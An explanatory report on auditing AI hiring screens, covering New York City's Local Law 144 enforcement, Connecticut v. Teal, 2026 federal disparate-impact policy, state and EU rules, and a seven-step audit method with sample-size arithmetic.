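An employer faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so 100 days of use could lead to fines of up to $149,000, though fines deter employers only if somebody looks for violations.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

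The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. Timko and Schmidt list them in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, a consulting firm that conducts such audits. These were possible breaches of the auditing law, so they don't show that any tool discriminated. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, their cases don't show how many others should have done so.

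The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and those who do know may struggle to complain. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to fully investigating those the Comptroller had identified. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

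### A balanced result with an unequal first step

Local Law 144 applies to a screen even if a person makes the final decision. The Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982; text on FindLaw) also lets people challenge a single step of a hiring process under federal law.

Connecticut required state employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors to pass a written exam first. Forty-eight Black and 259 White candidates took it. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, roughly 68% of the rate for White candidates, even though the state had already lowered the pass mark, apparently to reduce the gap. The state then promoted 11 Black candidates (22.9% of those who took the exam) and 35 White candidates (13.5%).

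The state argued that this final result, the "bottom line", excused the exam. The Court disagreed, 5 to 4. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, protects each person's opportunity to compete. The four Black employees who sued had failed the exam, so the promotion of other Black candidates didn't help them.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that a claim of disparate impact depends on statistics about groups. He thought that if employees can use a group's pass rate as evidence of discrimination, the employer should be able to answer with that group's promotion rate. His argument is reasonable if the law aims at equal results for groups, but it does little to help a qualified person rejected because of an irrelevant test.

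Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over one step of a hiring process if the whole process has no adverse impact. The Court explained that this policy concerns which cases the agencies pursue, so it doesn't conflict with *Teal*. The agencies themselves had stated that the Guidelines didn't settle the legal question and that a rejected person could still sue. An employer whose overall hiring is balanced could therefore avoid a federal investigation and still lose a lawsuit over its screen.

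Under *Teal*, an employer can still defend an unequal screen by showing that the test is related to the job, but the ruling matters when the employer chooses how to combine scores. If applicants must pass all five questions, each question is a barrier like Connecticut's exam, and rejected applicants could challenge any question with a large gap. If the employer averages five ratings, no single answer rejects anyone, so applicants would more naturally challenge the total score, though *Teal* didn't involve such an average. An audit that reports the gap on each question and on the total would be useful under either rule.

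### Federal policy in 2026

Federal agencies have been giving up disparate-impact enforcement. The Justice Department's June 9 opinion rejected the Uniform Guidelines. It would also treat selection procedures such as aptitude tests as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Anyone challenging a practice would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. On this view, an employer might need only a plausible reason for asking about culture fit.

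The department's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start choosing people by race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view, arguing that the law protects qualified workers of every background by testing whether a screen measures what the job requires. The department's concern is real if an employer adjusts scores by race to reach a target, but much weaker if the employer removes a useless question for everyone.

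Other agencies have followed. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, announced that it had removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. That rule took effect on July 31 and changes little in practice for private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

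The section of Title VII on disparate impact is still law. A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as in the Workday case. Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but it wouldn't change the statute.

Changes to record-keeping could affect audits more directly, because audits need data on applicants' race and sex. In June the White House extended approval for the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. But the EEOC also plans to propose ending those requirements, according to *The Big Ten*, a summary of the agency's agenda by the law firm Constangy.

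The EEOC also wants to end the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers state how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 for the proposal in July. The report covers employees, not applicants, so ending it wouldn't remove the data that a hiring audit uses. But Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1, and the city might have to define its own if the report ends.

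### State and European rules

States can keep their own rules regardless of what federal agencies enforce. In Illinois, the state's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's regulations on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025 and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Colorado passed a broader law on AI in major decisions in 2024, but in 2025 it postponed the law's effective date.

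The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of such software must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

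These laws differ from New York City's in what an employer or developer must demonstrate. A rule against discriminatory use concerns the effect on applicants. Rules about training data cover how the developer built the model, but an employer could still ask a bad question of a model trained on good data.

### Testing the screen an employer actually uses

Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test the choices that made a difference in the experiments, such as whether ties are allowed or what the prompt says about the company. A more thorough audit could have seven steps:

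1. Copy the deployed screen exactly. This includes the model version, the full prompt, the software that reads résumés, the number of runs, the combination rule, the cut-off and the method of breaking ties.
2. Choose the main measure before seeing any results. The impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off is usually the best choice.
3. Run past applicants' résumés through the screen. Calculate the ratio at the real cut-off and several others, with limits for missing data.
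4. Run paired applications through the same screen. Give every résumé every name, and include pairs with identical names to measure random variation.
5. Change one setting at a time. Reword the question, reverse it, shuffle the applicants, allow or forbid ties, and try a different answer format.
6. Add pairs with a known better candidate, based on the employer's own job advertisements.
7. Plant a disparity by lowering the scores of a randomly chosen group, and check that the audit detects it.

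A model can behave differently once it is part of a working screen. Karvonen and Marks found that adding Meta's company details increased one model's racial gap from 2 percentage points to nearly 12. A vendor's audit of the model without those details would have missed most of that gap.

The fifth step tests whether the main result holds when the prompt is reworded. Suppose the impact ratio is 0.85 with the employer's wording and 0.70 with a paraphrase that means the same thing. The employer's screen still has a ratio of 0.85, but a small edit to the prompt could change that, so the employer should test every edit. The employer should also retest when the model is updated, even if the annual audit isn't due.

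The planted disparity should be about as small as the smallest one that matters, which depends on the cut-off. If half the applicants go forward, a standardised gap of about 0.28 lowers the impact ratio to 0.80. If only a tenth go forward, a gap of 0.13 is enough. Vohra and Ravikiran's method reliably detected a planted gap of 0.25 but not one of 0.10, so a similar audit might be precise enough for an employer that advances half its applicants but not for one that advances a tenth.

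### Cost, confidentiality and small samples

The computing cost of an audit like this is probably manageable. Testing 200 résumés with eight names, five versions of the prompt and three runs takes 24,000 requests, which would cost $240 at an assumed price of one cent each. The time of the people who design and check the tests will cost far more. A vendor could spread much of that cost across its customers by building the test cases once, but each employer would still need to run them with its own question and cut-off. A small employer that can't afford all seven steps could start by shuffling the order of applicants and checking the ratio at its real cut-off.

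Vendors worry that an audit will reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the screen. But they don't have to publish everything an auditor sees. Gerchick and colleagues recommend letting auditors run whatever tests they choose through an interface that keeps the model's internal numbers private. The public could then see the results and the criterion without seeing the full prompt. Local Law 144 already requires employers to disclose the qualifications and characteristics a tool assesses. If unqualified applicants can pass the screen just by knowing the criterion, keeping it secret only partly solves the problem.

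Legal risk is harder to deal with, because an employer that finds a disparity may create evidence for a future lawsuit. The Workday case shows that a company can sometimes keep its tests private by running them through its lawyers. Confidential tests can help the employer fix a screen but can't reassure anyone else, so a law meant to inform applicants has to require that at least some results be published.

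Small samples are the most serious technical problem, especially for selective employers. If the true impact ratio is 0.80, an auditor comparing pass rates needs about 310 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap when half of applicants pass. When only a tenth pass, the auditor needs about 2,900 in each group. Many employers will never have that many applicants from a small group. Local Law 144 allows auditors to leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore calculate the ratio themselves, but it may be unreliable with so few applicants.

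An auditor can get more information from the same applicants by comparing scores as well as pass rates. If scores follow a bell curve, about 970 applicants per group would be enough to detect the gap in the second case. Combining several years of data also helps if the employer has kept the same question, model and cut-off. Paired applications don't need real applicants from the group, but they can't replace outcome statistics for finding the effects of a neutral criterion.

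Running more tests produces more false alarms. If an auditor compares 14 groups under 12 versions of a screen, and none of the 168 differences is real, about eight will still look significant at the usual 5% level. A dishonest auditor could publish only the version with the smallest gap, a practice that Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking". Choosing the main measure in advance and publishing the results of every version would make both problems easier to spot.
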